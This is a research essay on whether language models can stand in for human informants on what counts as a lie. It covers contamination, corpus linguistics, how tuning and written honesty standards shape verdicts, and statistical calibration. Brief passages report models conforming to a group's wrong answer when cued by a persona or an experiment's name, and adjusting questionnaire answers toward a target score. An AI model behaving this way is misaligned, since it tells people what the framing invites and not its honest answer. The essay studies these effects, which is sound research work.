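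Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy tested language models on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models generally assigned a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". But when asked whether a sentence was good English, they could give answers that conflicted with those probabilities. So a model can learn a pattern of use and still describe it wrongly.

This is a serious objection to asking a model what "lie" means, but a weaker one to asking whether Tessa lied, since that question uses the word without asking for its meaning. Still, a short story followed by "Did she lie?" is an unusual thing to write. Outside surveys, it probably appears most often in ethics worksheets, philosophy articles and requests for advice, so the format alone could make the model more likely to answer from a definition.

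A researcher could avoid this by measuring which words a model expects next instead of asking it a question. Millière and Buckner describe how linguists test grammar by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. To test honesty words, the researcher could give a base model the story and the start of the housemate's message to her friend, then measure the probability that the next word is "lied". "Lied" is a common word and would tend to get a higher probability than "misled" whatever the story, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with other endings, such as one where Tessa says outright that she has paid and one where she really has paid.

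What a model says about usage can still be accurate. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the materials of 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, including moral judgment and the interpretation of remarks. They measured the distance between the distributions of a model's answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In the text experiments, the median distance for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.29 when they ran it ten times on each question and 0.11 when they asked it to predict the distribution of people's answers.

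So this model did better at describing people than at answering like a sample of them. It may be worth asking a model both whether Tessa lied and what share of English speakers would say she did. But any survey results in its training text are especially likely to affect its answer to the second question.

### Has the model memorised the studies?

Contamination is the presence of a study's materials or results in the text a model was trained on. *Machine Psychology* (2023) warned that many researchers were giving models published vignettes word for word, so the models might be reproducing familiar text. The worry has proved correct for famous questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the items, knew how to score them, and could adjust their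 answers to reach a particular score.

Stories about lying are less famous. If a model has memorised any, Coleman and Kay's eight stories are good candidates because they have been in print since 1981.

Wu and colleagues took 175 experiments from a broader set of studies, removed details that identified the paper, and asked models to name it from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. They then tested whether each model matched people better on the experiments whose titles it had recalled more accurately. The correlations were small (0.10 to 0.12), and none was statistically significant.

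This is fairly reassuring, but all three correlations were positive, and a test with so few experiments could easily miss a modest effect. A model may also have learned a result without learning the paper's title. The gap between the models' answers and the human results is stronger evidence against repetition. The best R² on text experiments was 0.59, while people's answers were consistent enough to allow about 0.93. A model reciting published averages should have done much better than 0.59.

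A model can also go wrong by recognising an experiment and acting out its best-known result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They go along with the group about a third of the time. Bose gave models a transcript in which five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented it as a routine task. He also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, and in some runs described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony.

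| Model and prompt | Conformed (lines) | Conformed (symbols) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment not named | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment named | 83% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120B, experiment named, "agreeable" | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, experiment named | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, experiment named, "agreeable" | 46% | 4% |

The drop from 46% to 4% is what we'd expect if Llama's conformity depended on the textbook version of the task. The agreeable gpt-oss-120B conformed nearly as often with the symbols, so memory of the original lines can't explain most of its behaviour. Bose notes that the experiment's name may have worked as an instruction to conform, whether or not the model had stored anything about Asch.

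None of this is about lying, but researchers could easily use the same design to study it. They could present Katerina's story once as part of Coleman and Kay's study and once as an ordinary anecdote, then do the same with a new story that has the same structure. If the model's verdict changed when the prompt named the study, they would have a reason to distrust its answers to the original stories.

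### People learn words from other people too

One reply to the circularity objection is that it would also disqualify human informants, since they too learn what "lie" means from other people. According to the linguist Hoey's theory of lexical priming, people learn how to use a word through repeated encounters with it, and Pace-Sigge notes that models learn from text in a similar way. What people hear said about a word also affects how they use it. A child whose parents insist that leaving something out is a kind of lying may well grow up to use the word that way.

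Philosophers of language have used a similar idea to argue that a model's words can have meaning. On the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a speaker can refer to something she knows little about, because her use of the word is connected through other people's use to the thing itself. Millière and Buckner survey attempts to extend this to models. Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use a name the way the person she learned it from did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some philosophers respond that mechanical repetition is enough for reference. But that would not be enough to make a model a useful informant. A linguist would learn nothing by asking a parrot about Tessa, even though the parrot's "liar" might inherit its meaning from its owner.

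The reply shows that learning from others doesn't disqualify an informant. But 200 survey participants have learned the word from different, though overlapping, sets of people, while 200 runs of a model all depend on the same training. More runs only give a more precise estimate of that one model's answer. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of runs of Gemma 4 26B from 5 to 50, its R² stayed at 0.48 or 0.49.

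Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people on the same experiments and miss on the same ones, so agreement between the two models is weak confirmation that people would answer the same way. Repeating an experiment with new participants is a better check. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with between 30 and 67 new participants each, the average R² between the new answers and the original ones was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

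People also learn "lie" in conversations where something is at stake. If the housemate accuses Tessa of lying, Tessa can object that she never said she had paid, and both learn something about what the other counts as a lie. A child who calls his sister a liar for getting the time wrong will probably hear that she only made a mistake. Training text records many such exchanges, but the model had no part in them and nothing to gain by being understood. Pace-Sigge concludes that models still lack a connection to the world and a need to communicate. It isn't obvious how much this matters for an informant. If a model's judgments about new stories matched people's, learning from written records would have been enough for this purpose.

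A survey researcher can ask participants where they grew up, what their first language is and whether they have studied philosophy, and can exclude anyone who has read about Katerina. She can't expect useful answers to such questions from a model.

### Searching a corpus instead

Long before language models, linguists studied written usage with corpora, which are searchable collections of texts, usually chosen to represent a language or some part of it. Bluhm (2013), in *Don't Ask, Look! Linguistic Corpora as a Tool for Conceptual Analysis*, argued that philosophers should use corpora to test their claims about ordinary words. Most philosophers relied on their own intuitions, supplemented by dictionaries and web searches. Bluhm thought they were right to look beyond intuition but were doing it badly, and that corpora also had some advantages over surveys.

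In *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, Sytsma illustrates corpus analysis with the word "table". He counts which words most often appear near it, then reads 100 randomly chosen lines that contain it. A little over half are about furniture, and about a third are about tables of information. This method doesn't require asking anyone a question that might influence the answer.

Rare uses are harder to study. Two legal scholars read 100 random lines containing "vehicle" and found that 91 referred to automobiles and none to bicycles. A more targeted search found a few texts that counted bicycles as vehicles. Sytsma warns against inferring too much from absence, and notes that even "automobile" is missing from the 50 words that most often appear near "vehicle" in the corpus he used. Likewise, a corpus might have no examples of "she lied, although what she said was true" only because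 people rarely have reason to write it.

Corpora have a bigger problem with "lie". A line such as "he lied to me about the money" reports an accusation, but it usually leaves out the man's exact words and what he believed when he said them. Without these, nobody can tell whether the writer is describing an outright falsehood or a deceptive implicature. The researcher also has to discard uses of "lie" that mean "recline". A vignette includes the missing facts, but the question that follows it is artificial, so the two methods complement each other. Sytsma argues for combining corpora with surveys in general, and finds that the two give very similar results for "vehicle".

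In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who favour corpora, reject the idea that a model combines the strengths of both methods because it learned from a huge amount of natural text and can also judge a story. They argue that size doesn't make a collection representative, and that the developers of ChatGPT disclose too little for anyone to know whose language it represents. It is also nearly impossible to tell which texts a given answer draws on, whereas with a corpus anyone can read the lines behind a count and challenge how the researcher classified them.

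They add that even representative training text would not settle whether the public uses "landscaping" to include a trampoline. This is true, but corpora have the same limitation. Even a perfectly balanced corpus would not show whether people think Tessa lied unless it contained enough cases like hers, with the facts included.

Mark Davies of English-Corpora.org has compared models directly with corpora, and his *AI/LLM integration with the corpora from English-Corpora.org* summarises more than 100 tests. Models were poor at producing word and phrase lists that matched the corpus counts, such as a list of the nouns that most often follow "dark", but better at working with a list they were given. In *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?* (2026), he says they can rank such nouns by frequency fairly well, or pick the genre where a word is most common, though less accurately than a corpus.

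Judging a story is more like ranking a given list than producing one, so these results mildly favour using models as informants. But a model's own examples of how people use "lie" would be a poor substitute for real ones. The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they can't be repeated exactly on later models. In *Corpora and AI / LLMs* (2025), Davies predicts that his published results will end up in the training text of future models, whose answers may then match the corpus counts suspiciously closely. He therefore links to the original conversations.

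### Whose usage?

"How people use 'lie'" is vague until someone specifies which people. Corpora often label texts by country, genre and date, so a researcher can compare Irish with American usage, or fiction with academic prose. A model has learned from a mixture of these, and the question "Did Tessa lie?" does not specify which part of the mixture the answer should reflect. Davies reports that models can identify fairly well the countries in which a given word is most frequent, so they have some of this information. But a researcher would have to ask about a particular variety and then check the answer against how its speakers use the word.

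Adha found that truth matters more for the Indonesian *bohong* than for "lie". English makes up a large share of many models' training text, so a model's answers about *bohong* could partly reflect how the English word is used. A researcher could check this with Katerina's accidentally true statement. If a model gave the same answer about Katerina in Indonesian as in English, even though the two groups of speakers differ, that would suggest its answers in one language reflected usage in the other.

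Usage also varies with register, the kind of language that suits an occasion. A newspaper might avoid "lied" for fear of a libel suit while commenters under the article use it freely. People probably use the word often in spoken quarrels, but these mostly go unrecorded. Waldon and colleagues point out that models trained on web pages also inevitably learn from the output of earlier models. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared texts that people and models had written from the same prompts, and found systematic differences in grammar and rhetorical style. It did not examine honesty words, but models' uses of these words could also reach later models. If people post a chatbot's explanation of why Tessa didn't lie, later models may learn from it just as they learn from text written by people.

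### Tests that could separate the sources

The easiest test is to write new stories. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends using materials that are very unlikely to be in the training text, or that appeared after the model's cutoff date, although outsiders can't verify that date. If a story is new, the model can't be repeating a published rating of it, but it could still be applying a definition it has read.

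Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, though not with honesty words. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with 476 real ones, which made them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. According to a later version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies appeared. Memory of published results therefore probably doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy, at least for the direction and rough size of effects.

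Another option is to alter a known story so that the published answer no longer fits. If the hotel manager had owned one car instead of four, "I own one car" would have been honest. A model that still answered "lied" would be relying on its memory of the original story. The test is easy to pass, though, because almost any definition of lying would lead a model to change its answer.

*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) similarly retold the runaway trolley dilemma as an air crash with the same structure. Most models answered the two versions inconsistently. This might be due to contamination, but many models were also inconsistent within the classic story, calling it permissible to divert the trolley and then not diverting it, or the reverse. People might also react differently to planes and trolleys. An altered story about lying would need a new human sample for the same reason.

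New and altered stories mainly test whether a model has memorised vignettes. To find out how much a model relies on definitions, a researcher could test it on words that have few definitions. Philosophers have written a great deal about "lie" but much less about "fib", "fob off" or "string along". If a model matched people as closely on these words as on "lie", definitions would probably not explain its success. A worse match would be hard to interpret, because these words are also rarer.

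Researchers can check this more directly when a model's training text is public. Waldon and colleagues name the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as leading developers of such models. A researcher could search the text for Coleman and Kay's stories and the published ratings, and use only materials that don't appear there. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends this kind of audit. An exact search would miss paraphrases, such as a blog post that retells Katerina's story with a boy and a spelling test.

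She could also train a small model on text after removing every passage that discusses what lying is, leaving the ordinary accusations and denials. Linguists have run similar experiments with grammar. Millière and Buckner cite models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb, which still made the two agree when other words came between them. If a model trained without the removed passages judged Tessa as people do, the best explanation would be that it had learned to do so from ordinary use. Removing the right passages would be difficult, and a small model might fail simply because it is small.

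Finally, a model could be trained only on text older than the studies. Gries, in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, uses two word-embedding models, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur around it. One was trained on web pages collected in 2014 and the other on American English of the 1950s, decades before Coleman and Kay's experiment. An embedding model can show which words are used most like "lie", but it can't judge a story. A full language model trained on similarly old text could, and its judgment of Katerina couldn't come from the surveys. That judgment could still reflect the dictionaries and moral philosophy of the time, and if it differed from people's judgments today, the reason could be that the word has changed.

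## How tuning changes what a model says about honesty

A model learns most of what it knows about "table" or "vehicle" in the first stage of training, from text that people wrote for other purposes. It also learns about honesty words in the tuning stage, when developers teach it to be honest and so have to decide what counts as dishonest. When a tuned model answers that Tessa lied about the electricity bill, the verdict could come from ordinary usage, definitions or old survey stories, or from the developer's decision.

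### How a company's view gets into a model

One way is through human raters. They compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores should predict how often raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. Almeida and colleagues reasoned that human feedback should, if anything, make a model's answers more like people's. That is plausible for the majority's view, but the minority's view can easily get lost. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for straying from the untuned model. If training reached its target exactly, the odds between two answers would change as follows:

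odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

Suppose the untuned model is equally likely to answer that Robert lied and that he didn't, and raters prefer "he lied" 58% of the time. If β is 1, the tuned model will answer "he lied" 58% of the time. If β is 0.1, it will give that answer 96% of the time, although the raters are as divided as before. This may be one cause of the correct-answer effect. Raters mostly compare replies to users' requests rather than verdicts on characters in stories, so they teach a model about the word "lie" only indirectly.

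A model can also judge answers itself. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added a step called Constitutional AI to Claude 2.1's training. As Almeida and colleagues describe it, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developers use the results for further training. In the full method, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model also reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings.

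For example, a user asks whether his short story is ready to send to a publisher, and it isn't. One possible answer is that the story needs another revision. The other truthfully praises the lively dialogue but doesn't mention that the story isn't ready. If the principle is "choose the more honest answer", the judging model has to use the sense of "honest" it already has to decide whether the second answer is dishonest. A judge that finds nothing wrong with the second answer will sometimes prefer it, and the model trained on those choices will learn to answer that way.

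If the developers leave "honest" undefined in the principle, the judge will rely on what it learned from ordinary text, so ordinary usage still has an influence. The more fully they define the word, the more the judge applies the company's own view instead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's current standard, a long document written mainly for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say it plays a crucial role in training. They want Claude to meet a much higher standard of honesty than many people set for themselves, and say it should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with.

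OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts its main rule on honesty under the heading "Do not lie". By default, the model should not mislead anyone. Saying something it knows to be untrue counts as "lying by commission". Deliberately withholding a fact counts as "lying by omission" if the fact would significantly change what the user believes.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
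|---|---|---|
| Lying | Almost never acceptable | Not acceptable by default, but explicit instructions can override this |
| Misleading with a true statement | A form of deception | Misleading, and "lying by omission" if the model deliberately withholds something important |
| White lies | Not acceptable, even about a disliked gift | Fit the description of "lying by commission" |
| Withholding information | Often acceptable, because the duty to share is weak | "Lying by omission" if it would materially change the user's understanding |
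| Saying something false because the user asked for it | Not a breach of honesty | Acceptable if the instruction is explicit |

Anthropic lets a business present Claude as "Aria" and keep quiet about the underlying model, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. By contrast, in OpenAI's example, a business tells a bot named Fred, which runs on GPT-4, to deflect or say it doesn't know when users ask about the underlying model. OpenAI marks "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as the right response. In another example, the developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. A correct answer in kilometres breaks the rules if the model doesn't mention that it can't use miles, because the omission misleads the user.

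Both documents rely partly on the ordinary meaning of honesty words. In their section on honesty, Askell and colleagues define deception, manipulation and sincere assertion, but use "lie" without defining it. In their preface, which is not officially part of the constitution, they explain that they use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. OpenAI takes "lying by omission" from everyday English but describes it broadly. The doctor who tells a dying mother "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" withholds the one fact that matters, so on OpenAI's wording he has lied. In Anthropic's terms he has deceived her by misleading implicature, which Anthropic treats separately from asserting something he believes to be false.

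OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

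Companies don't assume that their models follow these documents. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, including its defaults on honesty. *SpecEval* (2025) covers different developers' specifications and uses models as judges. So a researcher can't predict a model's verdict on Tessa just by reading the standard. If the model's verdicts regularly differ from the standard, that is some evidence that they come from elsewhere.

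### A white lie about a scarf

Ruth gives her nephew Owen a scarf that he finds hideous. He says "I love it," hoping she will believe him, and she does. Anthropic gives essentially this example of a white lie that many people accept but Claude should not tell. Mowshowitz comments on that passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, where he says he keeps a similar code but acknowledges that many good people tell white lies more freely.

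So far the disagreement is about whether it is acceptable for Owen to say this, not about what to call it. His remark has all three features of Coleman and Kay's prototypical lie, including the intent to deceive that the polite dinner guest lacked. Most people would probably call it a lie, even if only a white one.

"Dishonest" is a harder case. Suppose 60% of English speakers would answer no to "Was Owen being dishonest?", perhaps because they reserve the word for people who deceive others for gain. A model trained to avoid such remarks for the sake of honesty might well answer yes on every run. If Anthropic then asked Claude about Owen to check whether its own standard of honesty fits ordinary usage, a yes might only reflect that standard, even though it would seem to confirm the fit. This problem is more specific than the general worry that models repeat what people have written, because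 a single organisation supplies both the standard and the informant.

Asking Claude a thousand times wouldn't help, and neither would asking a newer Claude that Anthropic had trained on the same constitution. Askell and colleagues also list several Claude models among the constitution's contributors, so some of what a later Claude learns about honesty may have come from an earlier one.

The constitution's more unusual definitions could help to detect this. Askell and colleagues define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. Ruth might well prefer a white lie to the truth about her scarf. If so, Owen did not deceive her under this definition, even though she believed his white lie. Few ordinary speakers would say that he didn't deceive her. If Claude regularly said so and other developers' models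 did not, the constitution would be the likely reason.

The student who denies cheating to a dean who has proof could serve as another test. Askell and colleagues exempt "performative assertions", which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. The student and the dean both know that the student doesn't believe his denial. A very literal reading of the exemption might cover him, although he presents the denial as sincere and Askell and colleagues surely did not have him in mind. If a model answered "he didn't lie", its answer would differ from that of almost all of Arico and Fallis's participants, and the reasons it gave might indicate whether it was using the exemption.

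Askell and colleagues write that their honesty principles concern only Claude's own assertions, so Claude might not apply the standard to Owen at all. It could in principle refuse to tell white lies and still apply "dishonest" to other people exactly as most speakers do. But Askell and colleagues also report that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. Training it never to flatter people about gifts might therefore also affect its verdict on someone who does.

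### Base models and their tuned versions

If tuning influences a model's verdicts, the tuned version's verdicts should differ from the base version's. Purushothama and colleagues tested both versions of six of the models in their insurance study. The table shows how many of the 138 claims each version judged to be covered when asked the plain yes/no question. For 84 of the claims, most people thought the policyholder was covered. The R² columns show how closely each version's answers tracked people's under whichever of the nine wordings gave the closest match.

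| Model | "Covered", base | "Covered", tuned | Best R², base | Best R², tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The number of "covered" verdicts was higher after tuning in two pairs, lower in three and unchanged in one. It ended up closer to the human total in only two. (The tuned Llama 70B is from a later release than its base model, so tuning may not explain that whole difference.)

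The totals can mislead. The base version of Llama 8B had a total of 80, against 84 for people, but its R² was only 0.04, so its answers barely predicted which claims people thought were covered. The tuned version rejected every claim when asked the yes/no question, but under its best wording its answers matched people's somewhat better than the base version's did. R² was higher after tuning in four of the six pairs, though it stayed low in all but the largest pair.

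The only consistent effect of tuning was to widen the range of probabilities the models gave. Gemma 7B's probabilities ranged from 0.19 to 0.49 before tuning and from 0 to 1 after it. This fits the calculation about Robert, in which tuning turned a slight preference into near certainty.

The shifts are probably side effects of training models to answer questions and follow instructions, since these developers are unlikely to have set out to teach a particular view of car accessories or burst pipes. If a model answers "Did Tessa lie?" differently after tuning, it is therefore risky to attribute the whole difference to the company's honesty standard. If "yes" became 40 percentage points more common for that question but also 38 points more common for "Is a bicycle a vehicle?", only about two points of the first increase might be specific to honesty.

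Raimondi and colleagues, who found a larger side-effect gap in tuned models, partly avoided this problem because they measured the gap as the difference between two ratings. A general tendency to give high ratings would largely cancel out. A researcher could do the same for lying by taking a model's rating of Robert's remark about "kissing a woman" and subtracting its rating of the version in which he adds that the woman was Pia. The researcher could then compare this difference between the base and tuned models. This still wouldn't distinguish the effect of a written honesty standard from that of training in moral judgment more generally.

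### Did OpenAI steer GPT-4?

Almeida and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had caused GPT-4's tendency not to call deception obligatory, but they couldn't test this. OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4's training beyond the use of human feedback, and it never released the base model. The researchers also had no access to the answer probabilities of any model in their study, so they couldn't see whether "obligatory" had been nearly as probable as the answer given.

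GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the first version of the Model Spec dates from 2024. If OpenAI did steer GPT-4, it must therefore have done so through raters, sample answers or unpublished instructions. Even the first Model Spec doesn't seem to have given lying much prominence. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, but neither that list nor the list of rules has an item on lying.

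Even a base model might avoid "obligatory", simply because people often write that a lie was understandable or forgivable but rarely that someone had a duty to deceive. GPT-4 may also have been reluctant to call any normally wrong act a duty. A researcher could check this with a story in which someone has to break a promise to save a life. If GPT-4 avoided "obligatory" there too, there would be much less reason to suspect a reluctance specific to deception.

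Llama 2 was the obvious model for comparing answers before and after tuning, because Meta had also released versions that it had not tuned for chat. But Llama 2 Chat never picked any of the options in the deception study, so it gave no answers to compare.

### What other developers' models can add

Models from different companies can serve as a partial check on one another, especially where the companies' standards differ. The doctor's case is a good test. If OpenAI's models mostly answered that he lied, and Claude mostly answered that he misled the patient without lying, the difference would match the wording of the two standards. It would be hard to attribute to the training text, since the companies use much of the same public writing. A researcher would also need stories on which the standards agree, to check that OpenAI's models weren't just more likely to answer "lied" to any story.

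If the models agreed about the doctor, the difference in wording probably wouldn't matter much for their verdict. But their agreement wouldn't show that they had learned the verdict from ordinary speakers, because companies also borrow from one another. Google, as quoted by Almeida and colleagues, describes a recipe for Gemini's tuning data as "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Anthropic has released its constitution under terms that let anyone use it for any purpose, presumably including training a competitor's model.

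Base models can also learn the published standards before any tuning, because the constitution, the Model Spec and many articles about them are on the web. The training data of a base model trained in late 2026 probably includes discussion of "lying by omission" in OpenAI's sense. An older base model would not have been trained on these documents, but it would also be less capable and might misread the story.

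A developer could run a much better experiment than any outsider can. It could tune two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one copy gets no material about honesty, and then ask both about Owen, Tessa and the doctor. It could also tune a third copy on a deliberately odd standard, under which only false statements are lies, and check whether its verdict changes on Katerina, who told her mother she was sick and turned out to be right. If a small amount of such training reversed the verdict, the developer would know how easily its own standard could have shaped the original answer. It would still have to ask English speakers to find out which copy uses the word as they do.

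## Combining model answers with human answers

Even if researchers have to ask English speakers, a model might let them ask fewer questions. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 stories about lying and can afford human answers to only 200. She could use a model for the rest if she had good reason to trust it or a way to allow for its mistakes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues contrast these two strategies in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026).

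### Interchangeable or corrected

In the first strategy, the researcher compares model and human answers on some stories and, if they match well enough, uses the model alone on others. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. It assumes that the developers did not train the model on the test stories. If they did, a good match might come from memory and not carry over to new stories. It also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare.

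The second assumption can fail even when a model looks accurate. In Karen's case, 94% of people said "lie" when the statement was false and 58% when it was true. A model that estimated 84% and 68% would have the average exactly right (76%) and each share within ten points, but it would put the effect of truth at 16 points instead of 36. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

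The researcher can avoid the first assumption by listing every story she wants to draw conclusions about, for example every combination of certain speakers, motives and statements, and testing the model on a random sample from the list. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the stories. The second assumption is harder to avoid. To check that the model's errors don't distort a comparison, she needs human answers for that comparison, and once she has them she has little need for the model's.

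Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether model answers would lead to the same conclusions as human ones. In the original experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and some also saw an AI-generated credibility label. Three models answered as personas based on the participants, and the researchers ran the same statistical analysis on every set of answers. The labels changed the ratings in every set. The effect was about the same size for GPT-5.2 as for people (0.002 against 0.003, on a measure of how much of the variation an effect accounts for). For Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.168, more than 50 times the human figure. Without the human data, the researchers could not have known which model to trust.

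In the second strategy, statistical calibration, the researcher collects human answers to a random sample of the stories and uses them to correct the model's answers. This can work even if the model is inaccurate, provided that the sample is random (or she knows each story's chance of selection), the model has not learned from these human answers, and there are enough of them to estimate its error. She controls most of these conditions. Hullman and colleagues therefore think calibration can support a confirmed finding, while heuristic validation is only good enough for exploratory work.

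### An invented example

The basic correction is

estimate = model mean on all items + (human mean − model mean on the items people also judged)

The part in brackets estimates the model's average error, with the sign reversed. The method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) connects prediction-powered inference to a much older technique in survey statistics.

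Here is an invented example. A model judges 2,000 vignettes and calls 62% of them lies. The researcher picks 200 at random and asks enough people about each to establish the majority verdict. The majority calls 52% of the 200 lies, while the model calls 60% of the same 200 lies. The corrected estimate is

62% + (52% − 60%) = 54%

This is slightly higher than the human figure of 52%. The model labeled a smaller share of the 200 as lies than of the full set, which suggests the random sample happened to contain a few too few lies.

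The benefit of using the model is a smaller standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. Using only the human verdicts, it is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or 0.035. If we treat the 200 and the 2,000 as independent samples, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(Var(model) / 2,000 + Var(human − model) / 200)

Each verdict counts as 1 for "lie" and 0 for "not a lie". The first variance is 0.62 × 0.38. If the model and the human majority disagree on a share *d* of the 200, the second variance is *d* − 0.08², because the average difference between their verdicts is 0.08.

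| Disagreements among the 200 vignettes | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Model not used | 0.035 | 200 |
| 44 | 0.034 | about 210 |
| 20 | 0.024 | about 426 |

The effective sample size is the number of vignettes people would have to judge to get the same precision without the model. With 44 disagreements, 2,000 model verdicts save the researcher from collecting human verdicts on about ten more vignettes. With 48 or more, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human verdicts alone. (The 200 are really part of the 2,000, so the standard errors for the corrected estimates are slightly too high.)

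With the basic formula, a model that disagrees with people on 44 of 200 vignettes is almost no help, even though it agrees with them 78% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople at that same rate on Martínez's items from court cases.

A refined version of the method gives the model less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human mean + λ × (model mean on all items − model mean on the judged items)

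Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. With 44 disagreements, the best value is about 0.52. This gives an estimate of 53% with a standard error of 0.030, about the same as judging 280 vignettes without using the model. The basic formula gained so little partly because it gave the model's answers too much weight.

The majority verdict also hides how divided people are, since a story that 51% of people call a lie counts the same as one that 99% call a lie. The researcher can avoid this by recording the share of people who said "lied" for each story instead of a 1 or a 0. The correction works the same way.

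### Gains in practice

Reported gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a model, which raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13%. Another study used 100 human answers as its benchmark and reported a gain of up to 14%. Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* reports gains of up to about 15% so far. In the invented example, a 15% gain would lower the standard error from 0.035 to 0.033.

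Wei and Zhu found even smaller gains when they estimated averages for 83 health and opinion questions from two large American surveys. The best language models raised the effective sample size by only 2.6% for one survey and 2.8% for the other, while conventional statistical models trained on people's answers raised it by about 7% to 12%.

These gains are small mainly because individual answers are hard to predict. In Wei and Zhu's study, the models had to predict each person's answer from facts such as age, education and income. If predictions account for a share R² of the variation in answers, and the set of predictions is very large, the effective sample size is roughly

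*n* / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.10 therefore gives a gain of 11%. People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

Predicting the majority's verdict on a story should be easier, because much of the variation between individuals averages out. The gains in a study of lying could therefore exceed 15%, but no published study seems to have tried this with honesty words.

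### How many people is a model worth?

The correction improves an average over many stories, but it doesn't estimate what share of people think Karen lied. For single questions, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*. They asked sixteen models to predict what share of the public would choose each answer to a survey question. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of *r* randomly chosen people. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, which were too recent for the models to have seen the results in training.

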